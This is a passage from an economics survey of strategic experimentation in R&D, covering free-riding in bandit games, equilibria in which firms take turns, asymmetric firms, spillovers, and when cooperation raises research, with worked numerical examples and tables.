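In the joint optimum, every firm puts all its resources into the risky project until the belief falls to the cut-off, and then they all stop together. Costs and benefits are both proportional to the intensity of research, so at any given belief a second team gives up the same income as the first and has the same chance of success. It is therefore worth running every team whenever it is worth running one.

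The pace of research doesn't change what the firms eventually learn, because the amount they do depends only on the beliefs at which they start and stop. But spreading their 6.5 firm-years over a longer period would make them worse off. It would postpone the costs as well as the benefits, and a plan that is worth more than it costs is better carried out sooner. Suppose the five firms took turns, with only one team on the risky project at a time, until the belief reached 0.037. They would do the same amount of research and abandon a feasible project just as rarely, but it could take them 6.5 years. Their average value would fall from $14.2 million to $13.8 million.

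Keller and Rady find the same all-or-nothing pattern when a success isn't proof, but the pattern depends on a team costing the same however many others are at work. Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, argue that in practice the cost per team rises with the pace of research, because a larger effort has to rely on less able researchers and laboratories working at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. They model a single decision-maker who pays for information until it is time to build a prototype or drop the idea. The best pace rises and falls with the value of the project, so research speeds up after good news, and after bad news it slows down before stopping. They give the example of drug approval, where companies test a new drug in three successive phases of growing size. If costs were proportional to the pace, with no upper limit on the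 pace, an impatient decision-maker would buy all the information at once. This can't happen in the model of Keller and colleagues because each firm has only one unit of resources.

Firms also slow down gradually in an older model of a research race, Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), in which nobody knows how difficult the innovation is. As time passes without a success, the firms become more pessimistic, cut their spending, and may leave the race. So a company that gradually winds down a project isn't necessarily waiting for a rival to do the work. Moscarini and Smith's decision-maker, who has no rival, also winds down gradually after bad news.

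## How much do rivals experiment when each can watch the other?

Rivals who watch each other also wind a project down gradually, even if their costs give them no reason to. In Keller and colleagues' model, a lone firm works at full strength until it quits, and so do partners who plan together. If the same firms decide separately, they cut back early, entirely because of free-riding.

The example is the same as before, with s = 1 and g = 2 (in millions of dollars a year), λ = 0.5, r = 0.1 and a starting belief of 0.5.

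Keller and colleagues look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's research depends only on the current belief and each firm's plan is a best reply to the others' plans at every belief. This excludes threats to punish a firm for slacking, though such threats can support more research.

### Why the joint plan falls apart

Two partners would keep both teams on the risky project until the belief fell to 0.083. Rivals who decide separately would not stick to this plan, because each counts only its own gain from the news.

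At the joint cut-off, each of the N firms gains news worth exactly 1/N of what a research team costs. With two firms, a team costs $0.83 million a year at that cut-off, and each firm gains $0.42 million. With five firms, the team costs $0.93 million and each firm gains $0.19 million.

The temptation to stop begins much earlier than this. To see where, one has to work out a firm's best reply at any belief.

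### When a firm would rather let its rival work

Let c(p) = s − gp be the yearly income that a firm gives up by putting its whole team on the risky project. Let b be what one team's news is worth per year to a single firm. It is easiest to express a firm's value, u, as the steady yearly income that would be worth the same, so a firm worth $13 million has a u of 1.3. Then

b = λp[g − u − (1 − p)u′]/r,

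where u′ is the rate at which u rises with the belief. The first part, λp(g − u)/r, is the chance of a success times the gain from it. The rest is the loss from becoming more pessimistic when no success comes. At the point where a lone firm stops, u equals s and u′ is zero, which gives the 5p of the earlier calculation.

Now suppose the firm's rivals put a combined effort of K′ into the risky project, and the firm itself puts in a share k of its team. Its value is

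u = s + K′b + k(b − c).

The firm earns s from the safe project, gets news worth K′b without any effort of its own, and gains b − c for each unit of effort it makes. It should therefore make full effort if b is greater than c and none if b is less than c. If the two are equal, any amount of effort is equally good.

If b equals c, the equation becomes u = s + K′c. If b is greater than c, u is above that level, and if b is less, u is below it. So the firm can compare its value u with s + K′c(p). It works fully if u is higher, not at all if u is lower, and is willing to divide its team if the two are equal.

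At a belief of 0.3, for example, c is 0.4. The bar is $10 million if the rival does nothing, $12 million if it uses half its team, and $14 million if it uses all of it. A firm worth $11.5 million would work if its rival used less than 37.5% of its team and stop if it used more. The rival's research raises the bar because the firm gets news without paying for it.

At a belief of 0.3, each firm would be worth $11.4 million under the joint plan, well below the $14 million needed for it to experiment while its partner does. The plan's value falls below the required level at a belief of about 0.385. Between that belief and 0.083, each firm would gain by pausing while the other continued.

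Keller and colleagues use the same comparison to prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium is inefficient. The firms' average value can't exceed the value of the joint plan, which falls to s at the joint cut-off. But a firm needs a value well above s to be willing to experiment when all N − 1 rivals do. So there are some beliefs at which the joint plan requires every firm to experiment and at least one would rather not.

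### What identical rivals settle on

Since the firms are identical, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which they all behave alike. There is exactly one, and it has three regions. At high beliefs every firm works fully, and at low beliefs none does. In between, neither extreme is stable, because a firm wants to stop if its rivals are all working and wants to work if they have all stopped. Each firm must therefore divide its team, which it will do only if its value is exactly at the bar. With N − 1 rivals each investing the same share k, the bar is s + (N − 1)kc, so

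k = (u − s) / [(N − 1)c(p)].

To find u, Keller and colleagues use the other indifference condition, b = c, which links u to its slope. They also need the belief at which research ends, which must be the lone firm's cut-off, 0.143. If everyone stopped at a higher belief, one firm would gain by continuing alone. Below 0.143, even a firm with no rivals to learn from would quit.

The solution is simplest in terms of odds. Let z be the current odds that the project is feasible, divided by the odds at the lone firm's cut-off. Then

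u = s + μs(1 − p)(z − 1 − ln z),

where μ is r/λ, or 0.2 in the example. At a belief of 0.3, the odds are 3/7, which is 2.57 times the cut-off odds of 1/6. This gives u = 1.088, so a firm is worth $10.9 million. With one rival, its share is 0.088/0.4, or 22%.

| Belief | Share of team, two rivals | Total intensity, two rivals | Share of team, five rivals | Total intensity, five rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
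| 0.50 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 0.45 | 100% | 2.00 | 64% | 3.19 |
| 0.40 | 97% | 1.94 | 24% | 1.21 |
| 0.30 | 22% | 0.44 | 5.5% | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| 0.143 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two rivals start to cut back at a belief of 0.402, and five rivals at 0.466. Partners would still keep every team working at all the beliefs in the table.

### A project that nobody quite gives up

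If neither rival succeeds, they reach 0.402 after about five months and 0.3 after a year and a half. They take another eight years to reach 0.2 and more than a century after that to reach 0.15, and they never reach 0.143.

A lone firm would reach 0.2 in 2.8 years and give up after 3.6. By the end of the second year, it would have learned more than the two rivals combined. The rivals are still better off than the lone firm, because each pays for only part of the research.

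The belief falls ever more slowly because the share each firm invests shrinks roughly with the square of the belief's distance from 0.143. Near 0.143, each halving of the remaining distance takes about twice as long as the one before. In a 2003 draft, Keller and colleagues compared this to a joint paper that has lost its appeal. Each author spends less and less time on it, but nobody withdraws, and it may never be finished or abandoned.

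The last part of the path is unrealistic. At a belief of 0.15, each firm would have 0.04% of its team on the project, and a firm can't run a clinical trial at that scale. The predicted slowdown between beliefs of 0.4 and 0.2 is more credible, because a company could cut a programme to a quarter of its size.

### What makes rivals try harder

Adding rivals can raise or lower total research. Five firms together do more than two when the belief is above about 0.43, but less when it is below that. A firm divides its team between research and other work only if its rivals' combined research makes it indifferent between the two, and the amount needed doesn't depend on the number of rivals. At a belief of 0.3, that amount is 0.22 of a team, which a single rival supplies alone and four rivals supply at 0.055 each. Adding the firm's own share gives a total of 0.44 with two firms and 0.27 with five.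 Research stops at a belief of 0.143 in both cases.

The other factors work in the same direction as for a lone firm, but they can have large effects on intensity. The table shows how much each of two rivals invests at a belief of 0.3 when one factor changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Share of team at 0.3 | Belief at which research ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.143 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 38% | 0.083 |
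| Discount rate of 20% | 7% | 0.222 |
| Successes twice as frequent but half as valuable | 38% | 0.083 |
| Safe project earns $0.8 million | 84% | 0.100 |
| Safe project earns $1.2 million | 5% | 0.200 |

The safe return has the largest effect on how much the rivals experiment. Raising it from $0.8 million to $1.2 million makes them almost stop at a belief where they had been working nearly full time. If companies in one industry pursue uncertain projects much harder than companies in another, the reason may be that their scientists have less valuable alternative work, with free-riding making the difference larger.

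Patience does not get rid of free-riding, however. Keller and Rady (2019), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, studied firms that don't discount the future at all and also receive a little news from outside, for instance from published patents or articles. The share each firm invests where it uses both projects is then

k = (I − k₀)/(N − 1).

k₀ is the amount of outside news, measured in teams, and I is a firm's yearly gain from knowing the truth, divided by the cost of experimenting now. In the example, I is p(g − s)/c, or 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 at a belief of 0.3. With almost no outside news, two infinitely patient rivals would each assign 75% of their team to experimenting, while the joint plan would still require 100%. If a university did a fifth of a team's research, each rival would cut its share to 55%.

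The formula has the same form whether news arrives gradually or as occasional breakthroughs or setbacks, so firms have an incentive to free-ride even when a single success doesn't resolve the uncertainty. The beliefs at which firms stop research are again the same for any number of firms.

### Too little research and too slow

In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019), Hörner, Klein and Rady call the combined loss a "double inefficiency" because firms do too little research at a time and also stop too early. In their example with five firms, where a success isn't conclusive, the joint plan continues until the belief falls to 0.27, while the symmetric equilibrium stops at 0.40 and a lone firm would stop at 0.45. The rivals go a little further than a lone firm because one firm's good news can lead the others to experiment more while their results are still informative. In the model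 of Keller and colleagues, the first success settles the question, so the others' later results add nothing.

In the running example, we can measure the two losses separately by imagining firms that work at full strength but stop at 0.143. These firms do as much research as the rivals eventually would, but without the delay.

| Value per firm at the start | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan | $13.58 million | $14.22 million |
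| Full strength, but stopping at 0.143 | $13.48 million | $13.88 million |
| Symmetric equilibrium | $13.15 million | $13.20 million |
| One firm on its own | $12.91 million | $12.91 million |

With two firms, each loses $0.09 million by stopping too early and $0.33 million by working too slowly. With five firms, the losses are $0.34 million and $0.68 million. Most of the loss therefore comes from delay. An outsider would miss this by looking only at how pessimistic firms had become when they dropped a project.

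The table also shows that each rival is worth only $50,000 more when there are five firms than when there are two. However many firms joined, each rival would be worth at most $13.21 million at the start, whereas a partner's value would approach $15 million as the partnership grew.

### Taking turns

Firms that can't divide a team have to decide who works and who waits. A lone firm chooses a cut-off, working fully above it and not at all below it. Keller and colleagues prove that identical firms can't all behave this way in equilibrium, even if they drop out at different points.

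The two companies can't both follow cut-off rules. Suppose company A has the lower cut-off, so that it works alone on the last stretch down to a belief of 0.143 while company B waits. B gets the same news as A without doing the work, so B is worth more. Both companies are worth more at higher beliefs, and B is the first to be worth enough to work alongside a rival that is already working, at a belief of 0.377. Just above 0.377, B wants to work whatever A does, but A would still rather wait while B works. A therefore has to pause at these beliefs and start again at lower ones, which is not a cut-off rule. The companies can't share a single cut-off either, because just above it both would be worth barely more than the safe project, and each would leave the work to the other.

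In the simplest equilibrium with undivided teams, the companies therefore swap roles once. If no success comes, the example goes as follows:

| Belief | Company A | Company B | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 to 0.405 | Works | Works | 5 months |
| 0.405 to 0.377 | Waits | Works | 3 months |
| 0.377 to 0.143 | Works | Waits | 2 years 7 months |
| Below 0.143 | Stops | Stops | |

B works alone for three months even though A is about to do so for over two and a half years. According to the 2003 draft, A is in no hurry to reach its long solo stretch, while B wants that stretch to come sooner and is willing to work alone to bring it forward.

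Companies that take turns do 3.6 firm-years of research, the same as a lone firm or symmetric rivals given unlimited time, but they finish in a little over three years. At the start, A is worth $13.07 million and B $13.72 million, an average of $13.39 million, compared with $13.15 million in the symmetric equilibrium. At a belief of 0.2, symmetric rivals together have a twentieth of a team at work, while companies that take turns have a full team.

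Keller and colleagues prove that even the least fair arrangement of this kind gives the companies a higher average payoff than the symmetric equilibrium, at all beliefs where the symmetric firms would divide their teams. A is slightly worse off than in the symmetric equilibrium, but more frequent swaps can fix that. If the companies alternate often enough as the belief falls to 0.143, each can get close to $13.40 million. Sharing the work also keeps both companies working together for longer, until the belief falls to about 0.392 instead of 0.405, because neither is as badly off as A was. In the example, most of the gain comes from taking turns at all, and dividing the work more fairly adds very little to the total.

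The theory doesn't explain how two competitors would agree on who goes first. B's role is worth $0.65 million more than A's, so each would hold out for it, as the two drug companies did in the one-year game. The symmetric equilibrium needs no such agreement, which is a reason to take it seriously despite its poor results.

In principle, rivals can do nearly as much research in total as partners. If the companies swap roles infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, no turn is the last, and research can continue until the belief is arbitrarily close to the joint cut-off of 0.083. Each company does its turn because the other's begins only once the belief has fallen far enough, so neither needs to threaten the other. Research is still too slow, since only one team works at low beliefs.

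This result deserves little weight in practice. Hörner and colleagues point out that such equilibria have no counterpart if firms can change their plans only at set intervals, as companies that review their budgets every quarter do. Heidhues, Rady and Strack, in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, model firms that decide period by period. If everyone can see the results, research stops at the lone firm's cut-off, even if the firms can coordinate through a mediator. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) prove in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* that hiding the results leads to at least as much research as making them public.

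### When the firms are not alike

Real competitors are rarely identical, and their differences can make simple strategies possible again. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) models two firms, one of which learns faster from a feasible project, as a multinational oil company with better drilling technology might. If the gap is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms use cut-offs. The stronger firm keeps experimenting alone while the weaker one waits, because the stronger firm would gain too little from watching its rival to want to swap places.

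The gap in learning speed needn't be very large. In one of their examples, the weaker firm learns at 90% of the stronger firm's speed. The stronger firm works until the belief falls to 0.35, while the weaker one stops at 0.49, although a planner would keep it working until 0.41. This equilibrium gives the firms the highest combined value of any equilibrium. More frequent swaps help identical firms, but here they would replace the stronger firm with the weaker one for part of the time.

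The model predicts that small local oil companies will often wait for a multinational to strike oil, especially in developing countries, where the technology gap is likely to be wide. The article doesn't test this, and a small company might also wait because it can't afford to drill.

Firms can also differ in their safe projects. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2024), a large enough difference again allows both firms to use cut-offs, and the firm with the better safe project does less research. This could help explain why new technologies often come from start-ups and not from market leaders, which have more to lose by moving staff from existing products to something uncertain. But a firm with a better safe project would give up the risky one sooner even without a rival, so the pattern alone is not evidence of free-riding.

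The lack of an equilibrium in cut-offs also depends on the firms' projects being either both feasible or both infeasible. There is still no such equilibrium if bad projects sometimes succeed, as Keller and Rady found in their earlier work. But Klein and Rady (2010), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, find that one always exists if the firms are betting on opposite hypotheses, so that good news for one tends to be bad news for the other. Two drug companies testing competing explanations of the same disease would be in this situation, since each becomes more optimistic about its own project when it learns that its rival has failed.

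## Is cooperation better when a discovery also benefits the other firm?

In the model of Keller and colleagues, one company's success helps the other only by proving that the project works. A real discovery also changes what the other company earns, for instance because it can copy a new drug or sell a product that complements it. Besanko and Wu (2013), in *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning on the Tradeoff between R&D...*, compared competing and cooperating firms that choose between a safe investment and risky research. If a new product benefits the firms that did not discover it, competing firms invest no more than cooperating firms, both at any moment and in the amount expected at the outset, and welfare is no higher under competition. If the discovery hurts the other firms, competing firms can invest more in research than cooperating firms.

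### An illustration with two prizes

A small change to the running example, which builds on the model of Keller and colleagues rather than Besanko and Wu's, shows how this can happen. The risky project pays nothing until one firm makes a discovery, which ends the search. From then on the discoverer is worth a steady income of W million dollars a year and every other firm is worth L, measured the same way as u in the last section. At a 10% discount rate, a W of 2.4 means a firm worth $24 million. A firm that stays with the safe project forever earns s = 1 and is worth $10 million.

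The earlier example has W = 2.4 and L = 2. The first success there brings in $4 million at once and shows that the project will earn $2 million a year, which is worth another $20 million. The other company can then switch to the same project and is worth $20 million. We can keep W at 2.4 and vary L. An L of 1.5 could describe a company that follows its rival into the market on worse terms. An L of 1 describes a company that is as well off after its rival's discovery as if it had stayed with the safe project.

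A competitor compares the safe income it gives up, s, with its own gain from a discovery. At the point where it stops, λp(W − s)/r = s, which gives a cut-off belief of

p = μs/(W − s).

In the example this is 0.2/1.4 = 0.143. L doesn't appear because a company's own discovery brings it W, and it gets L only through its rival's work. (If L were below s, each company would also have to fear that its rival might succeed, and the calculation would change.)

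Partners add the other firms' gains to the discoverer's, so N partners stop at

p = μs/[(W − s) + (N − 1)(L − s)].

Two partners stop at 0.083 if L is 2, 0.105 if L is 1.5 and 0.143 if L is 1. Whether they continue longer than competitors therefore depends on the sign of L − s, the other firm's gain from a discovery made just as research is about to stop.

### The more the rival gains, the less each firm does

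Competitors also slow down before they stop, and L affects how much they slow down. A company's own team is worth λp[W − u − (1 − p)u′]/r a year to it. This is the earlier formula with W in place of g, and the cost is now all of s because W already includes the income from successes. A rival's team has the same chance of a discovery but would bring the company L instead of W, so it is worth less to the company by λp(W − L)/r, or p(W − L)/μ.

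A company that divides its team must be indifferent between the two projects, so its own team's work is worth exactly s. A rival's team is then worth s − p(W − L)/μ to it. If each of N − 1 rivals puts in a share k, the company's value is

u = s + (N − 1)k[s − p(W − L)/μ],

and solving for k gives

k = (u − s) / [(N − 1)(s − p(W − L)/μ)].

The share can't exceed 1. If the bracket is zero or negative, a rival's research doesn't help the company, and the company works at full strength.

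The indifference condition contains W but not L, so u doesn't depend on L wherever companies divide their teams. At a belief of 0.2, u is 1.015. The rival's team is worth $0.6 million a year to the company if L is 2 and $0.1 million if L is 1.5, so each company puts 0.015/0.6 = 2.5% of its team on the research in the first case and 0.015/0.1 = 15% in the second. If L is 1, the rival's team is worth −$0.4 million a year, and both companies put their whole teams on the research.

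| Other firm's value after a discovery | Partners stop at | Competitors stop at | Competitors start to cut back at | Competitors' share at 0.2 | Value per partner at the start | Value per competitor at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.083 | 0.143 | 0.402 | 2.5% | $13.58 million | $13.15 million |
| $15 million | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.217 | 15% | $12.53 million | $12.46 million |
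| $10 million | 0.143 | 0.143 | never | 100% | $11.53 million | $11.53 million |

The more a discovery benefits the rival, the less intensely the two companies search for it. At a belief of 0.2, the extra $5 million that separates the first row from the second adds nothing to the value of competitors. They are worth $10.15 million in both cases because they respond to the larger benefit by searching more slowly. Partners at the same belief are worth $10.57 million in the first case and $10.29 million in the second.

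The total investment expected at the outset, allowing for the chance that a discovery ends the search early, follows the same ranking. With a starting belief of 0.5, competitors invest an expected 2.6 firm-years. Partners invest an expected 3.3 firm-years if L is 2, 3.0 if L is 1.5 and 2.6 if L is 1.

### When competitors and partners do the same

In the last row of the table, the two arrangements give the same results. A discovery there gives the other company nothing beyond its safe income, so partners have no reason to continue research after competitors would have stopped.

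Competitors and partners can also invest the same amount for a while when L is higher, because both work at full strength while they are optimistic. If L is 1.5, competitors invest as much as partners for the first 15 months without a success, and less after that. An economist who compared joint and separate projects in their first year would find no difference in investment, even though the competitors have a motive to free-ride. Investment is also the same if both begin so pessimistic that even partners would not start.

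The gain from a discovery could also be divided differently. Suppose a discovery leaves the two companies worth $44 million together, as in the first row. Partners care only about the total, so they stop at 0.083 whoever gets the money. Competitors stop at 0.167 if the companies split the total equally, and at 0.143 if the discoverer gets $24 million. If the discoverer gets $34 million and the other company gets $10 million, competitors work at full strength and stop at 0.083, as partners would. A patent that gives the discoverer the whole gain and no more can therefore replace an agreement on research. Setting such a patent would be hard, because a regulator would have to know what the discovery is worth to both companies before anyone has made it.

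### Customers gain too

The partners' plan maximises their own profits, which leave out what customers gain from a discovery. Suppose that gain is worth $10 million. If L is 2, it would be best for society to continue research until the belief fell to 0.2/3.4 = 0.059, but partners stop at 0.083. If L is 1, it would be best to stop at 0.083, but both competitors and partners stop at 0.143. With a positive externality, cooperation brings research closer to the level that is best for society, but it can still leave too little.

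Cooperation can make matters worse when little leaks between firms that sell the same product, as in the cost-cutting example. Amir, Garcia and colleagues, in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, find that two such firms are in a prisoner's dilemma if spillovers are low. Each does research although both would earn more if neither did. In the example with no leak, an agreement to do no research would raise each firm's profit by about $90,000, but customers would pay $133 instead of $114.

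### When sharing results shrinks the prize

The illustration assumes that W and L are the same whether or not the firms cooperate. That is a strong assumption, because partners who share their results will both have the new product and compete to sell it. Choi examined this problem in 1993. *Cooperative R&D for a New Product under Convex Production Costs* (Mukherjee, 2023) summarises Choi's finding that sharing tends to lower the industry's profit after a discovery, so firms may not want to cooperate unless spillovers are high.

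Silipo and Weiss (2001), in *Cooperation and Competition in R&D with Uncertainty and Spillovers*, extend Choi's model. Each of two firms spends once on research, and more spending raises its chance of success. If only one succeeds and they have not agreed to share the discovery, it earns R1 and the other earns R2, which is zero if nothing leaks. If both succeed, or if one succeeds and they have agreed to share, each earns R3. More leakage lowers R1 and raises R2. Silipo and Weiss call spillovers "offsetting" if leakage lowers the firms' total revenue and "incremental" if it raises it. They expect incremental spillovers mainly for new products, for complementary goods, and between industries.

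Suppose spending $x million gives a firm a √x/10 chance of success, so a 20% chance costs $4 million and a 40% chance costs $16 million. With R1, R2 and R3 in millions, each competitor chooses a chance of R1/(200 + R1 + R2 − R3). Partners who share their results and set their budgets together each choose a chance of R3/(100 + R3). A lone discoverer earns $100 million if nothing leaks. If much leaks, it earns $45 million and the other firm earns $37 million. The table shows each firm's chance of success and expected profit in three cases.

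| | Separate research | Results shared, budgets separate | Results shared, budgets joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers earn $40 million each, nothing leaks | 38%, $14.8 million | 17%, $9.4 million | 29%, $11.4 million |
| Two sellers earn $40 million each, much leaks | 19%, $10.3 million | 17%, $9.4 million | 29%, $11.4 million |
| Two sellers earn $70 million each, nothing leaks | 43%, $18.9 million | 26%, $24.9 million | 41%, $28.8 million |

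In the first row, firms would refuse to share their results even if they could also agree on budgets, because a monopoly is worth more than two competing businesses. In the second row, the discoverer would lose most of its advantage anyway, so cooperating makes the firms better off and increases their research. Mukherjee attributes this pattern to Choi.

In the last row, a second seller enlarges the market enough to raise the firms' total revenue. The firms gain a lot from sharing, yet each does slightly less research than it would if they competed. So whether firms want to cooperate depends mainly on the type of spillover, while whether cooperation increases research depends mainly on its size. Silipo and Weiss also conclude this from their general model.

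They also find that an agreement to share results without joint budgets reduces research unless all the results would leak anyway. A shared laboratory leads to higher investment, profit and welfare than such an agreement because it avoids duplicated work.

Customers might prefer the agreement that firms refuse in the first row. Separate research produces the product with probability 62%, but leads to two sellers with probability only 15%. Partners who share results and set budgets together produce it with probability 49%, and both then sell it. Which is better for customers depends on how much they value lower prices compared with a better chance of getting the product.

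In Mukherjee's account of Choi's model, the partners share their results and set their budgets jointly, but in Silipo and Weiss's account they agree only on budgets. Firms can't lose by agreeing only on budgets, since they could always keep the budgets they would have chosen separately. In the first row, such an agreement would raise each firm's profit from $14.8 million to $15.6 million, so the reluctance to cooperate has to come from sharing the results.

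Mukherjee shows that even this reluctance can disappear if production costs rise steeply with output. One vaccine maker with a limited plant, for example, may earn less than two makers together. Suppose the price falls by $1 for each extra unit sold, and each extra unit costs $d more to make than the last. Two competing producers then earn more in total than a monopolist if d is above about 0.41. Firms may then want to share their results even if nothing would leak without an agreement.

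Firms may still not choose the agreement that is best for customers. In Mukherjee's model, they prefer to set their research budgets together, keep their results separate and license the discovery afterwards if only one of them succeeds. The licence includes a royalty on each unit, which raises the licensee's cost. Customers and society may be better off if the firms commit in advance to sharing their results. Mukherjee suggests that the government could tax customers and subsidise the firms to achieve this, though the right subsidy would be difficult to work out.

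### When only one firm's discovery helps the other

Das and Klein note that Besanko and Wu assume the firms are identical at the start. This assumption matters because unequal partners may want less research at first, even if no discovery leaves any firm worse off than the safe project would.

In the illustration, suppose the discoverer is worth $24 million whichever company it is, but A's discovery leaves B worth $20 million, while B's leaves A with only its $10 million safe project. The search then ends with the companies worth $44 million together if A makes the discovery and $34 million if B does. At a belief of 0.5, two competitors would both work at full strength, but partners would let A search alone and keep B's team on the safe project. Even if the companies knew that the project was feasible, they would be worth more together with A searching alone ($38.3 million) than with both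 searching ($35.5 million).

These partners start with half the competitors' intensity, but they continue until their belief falls to 0.083, while the competitors stop at 0.143. They therefore do less research at first and more later. The partners would also have to pay A for the part of its research that benefits only B.

Das and Klein find a related effect in a race where two firms seek the same breakthrough by an established method or an uncertain one, and one firm is better at the uncertain method. A cartel makes the weaker firm give up the uncertain method early, partly because its failures would also discourage the stronger firm. When the firms compete, the weaker one stays with that method longer than it would in the cartel, if there is any patent protection. The cartel earns more, but competing firms reach the breakthrough as fast as possible at some intermediate strength of patent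 protection, and the cartel does not.

### Discoveries that are worth more together

So far only one discovery mattered, but firms may be working on different products that make each other more valuable, such as a faster computer and software that needs one. Ochoa (2017) studied two such firms in *Coordinating Experimentation*. Each has its own uncertain project, and the feasibility of one project is independent of the other's. A firm that succeeds earns π, and if both succeed, each earns an extra γ.

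In Ochoa's one-period version, an investment costs c and succeeds if the project is good, which has probability p. If the other firm isn't investing, a firm invests when pπ is at least c. If the other firm is investing, it invests when pπ + p²γ is at least c. Suppose π is $100 million, γ is $50 million and c is $40 million. The firm then invests if p is at least 0.40 when the other firm doesn't invest, and at least 0.34 when it does. If p is between 0.34 and 0.40, there are two equilibria, one where both firms invest and one where neither does. At p = 0.37, each firm would make an expected $3.8 million if both invested.

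Here each company wants to do the same as its rival, unlike in the table for the one-year drug trial, so this isn't free-riding. Cooperation helps because it lets the firms choose the better equilibrium, and a credible promise might be enough to do that without a joint budget.

The difficulty returns when the firms can invest over time. In Ochoa's full model, a firm can't see the other's effort but learns of its success at once. A success ends a firm's own project, so a firm on its own would stop when its expected yearly payoff, λpπ, fell to its yearly cost. With λ = 0.5, a cost of $1 million a year and a π of $4 million, it would stop when its belief, p, fell to 0.5. If the other firm has already succeeded and γ is $2 million, the payoff from a success is $6 million, and the firm continues until its belief falls to 0.33.

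One firm's success therefore makes the other try longer, which may earn the first firm its extra $2 million. This encouragement effect is absent from the model of Keller and colleagues. But a firm also has a reason to wait, since it can save money by pausing until it knows whether the other product will exist.

Ochoa finds only one symmetric equilibrium, although games of this kind often have several. The firms do more research than they would if their products were unrelated, but less than would be best for them jointly. They begin with full effort if they are optimistic enough, then divide their effort, and finally stop. In numerical examples they stop too early. If they start out pessimistic, they may do no research when the best joint plan would be full effort.

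The benefit may also run in only one direction. Ochoa describes a model by Salish (2015) in which an innovation in one sector makes an invention in another more profitable, but not the reverse. This dependence leads the dependent firm to invest more if the other firm learns more slowly, and has no effect if the other firm learns faster.

When projects are complementary, firms may also choose the wrong ones to work on. Das and Klein summarise work by Choi and Gerlach (2014) in which two complementary projects differ in difficulty and firms know each project's chance of success. Competitors tend to duplicate each other's work on the easier project. More research in total wouldn't solve this, but an agreement to divide the projects might.

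### Waiting for someone to go first

A company can't reverse building a factory the way it can pull some of its team off a research project. When an investment is irreversible, each firm may want the other to invest first so that it can see the result before committing its own money. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which both firms lose by waiting but each hopes the other will go first.

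Décamps and Mariotti (2004), in *Investment timing and learning externalities*, model two firms that can invest in a project of the same unknown quality. Each knows its own investment cost but not the other's. Both see public background news, which can arrive only if the project is bad, so the firms become more optimistic as long as they hear nothing. The firm with the lower cost has more to lose by waiting, so it has a natural reason to invest first.

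Partners would also want the firm with the lower cost to invest first, but competitors take longer to reach that order because each must wait long enough to find out whether the other's cost is lower. Partners who told each other their costs truthfully would skip that wait, though they might still want to hear more background news before investing. In an earlier version of their paper, Décamps and Mariotti examine how the equilibrium changes if the first firm to invest gains an advantage.

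In Margaria's (2020) *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game*, each firm receives private news about its own project and also learns from whether the other firm has invested. The second firm to invest has an advantage, and the two projects may be closely related or unrelated. The result is again a war of attrition with one symmetric equilibrium, so firms wait even when their projects or information differ.

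Firms can be willing to go first sooner if they also benefit when others follow. Xu (2016), in *Strategic Management of Operational Resources under Uncertainty*, gives the example of organic cotton clothing in the mid-1990s. Nobody knew whether customers would pay more for clothes that looked and felt the same as others. Patagonia went first, and Gap could watch how its clothes sold. Patagonia stood to gain if Gap followed, because the two companies served different customers and growers' costs fell for all buyers as more companies bought organic cotton.

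In Xu's model, a follower that learns faster from the leader's sales only sometimes makes both firms more reluctant to invest first. Faster learning lets the follower decide sooner, but it also makes waiting for more evidence more worthwhile. If the firms start out pessimistic, the first effect is stronger. The follower enters earlier, the leader benefits sooner from that entry, and the first investment tends to come earlier too. If the follower is already close to investing, faster learning makes it wait for more evidence, and the leader has less reason to start.

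## What changes when a discovery takes profit from the rival?

In the illustration with two prizes, a rival's discovery never left a company worse off than its safe project would have. Many new products hurt rivals more, as when a better drug takes patients from an existing one. Besanko and Wu find that cooperation then has the opposite effect. The total investment firms expect to make at the outset is the same as under competition or lower, and society may be worse off.

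### Afraid to stop

Suppose the discoverer is still worth $24 million, but the other company is now worth $5 million instead of the $10 million it would have had from the safe project. In the notation of the illustration, L is 0.5. If the two companies act as partners, a discovery gains one of them $14 million and loses the other $5 million, so they stop when the belief falls to 0.2/(1.4 − 0.5) = 0.222.

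A competitor ignores the rival's loss. If its rival had already stopped, it would continue alone until the belief reached 0.143, as before. Competitors therefore never stop above 0.143, and they may continue below it. Suppose both expect to work until the belief reaches some lower level and then stop together. The belief falls by the same amount whoever does the work, so near the end, a month of work by A replaces a month of work by B. The difference to A between making the discovery itself and B making it is $19 million, not $14 million. At belief p, a year's work by A's team has a 0.5p chance of success, so it is worth $9.5p million, compared with $1 million from the safe project. A prefers to keep working as long as p is above 0.105.

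Wu (2023), a different Wu from Besanko's co-author, proves the general result in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*. When a discovery hurts the losers, every cut-off in a range has a symmetric equilibrium, and here that range runs from 0.105 to 0.143. The firms work at full strength until they reach the cut-off, without the gradual winding down that free-riding causes.

| | Stop at | Time until they stop | Expected investment at the outset | Value per firm at the start |
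|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 0.222 | 1.3 years | 2.0 firm-years | $10.60 million |
| Competitors who stop as early as they can | 0.143 | 1.8 years | 2.6 firm-years | $10.55 million |
| Competitors who stop as late as they can | 0.105 | 2.1 years | 3.0 firm-years | $10.48 million |

Competitors are better off the earlier they stop, but they have no obvious way to settle on the earliest date. Even if they do, each is worth less than the $10 million it would have if both dropped the project during the last part of the search, once the belief falls below about 0.31. Neither drops it, because the other could still make the discovery.

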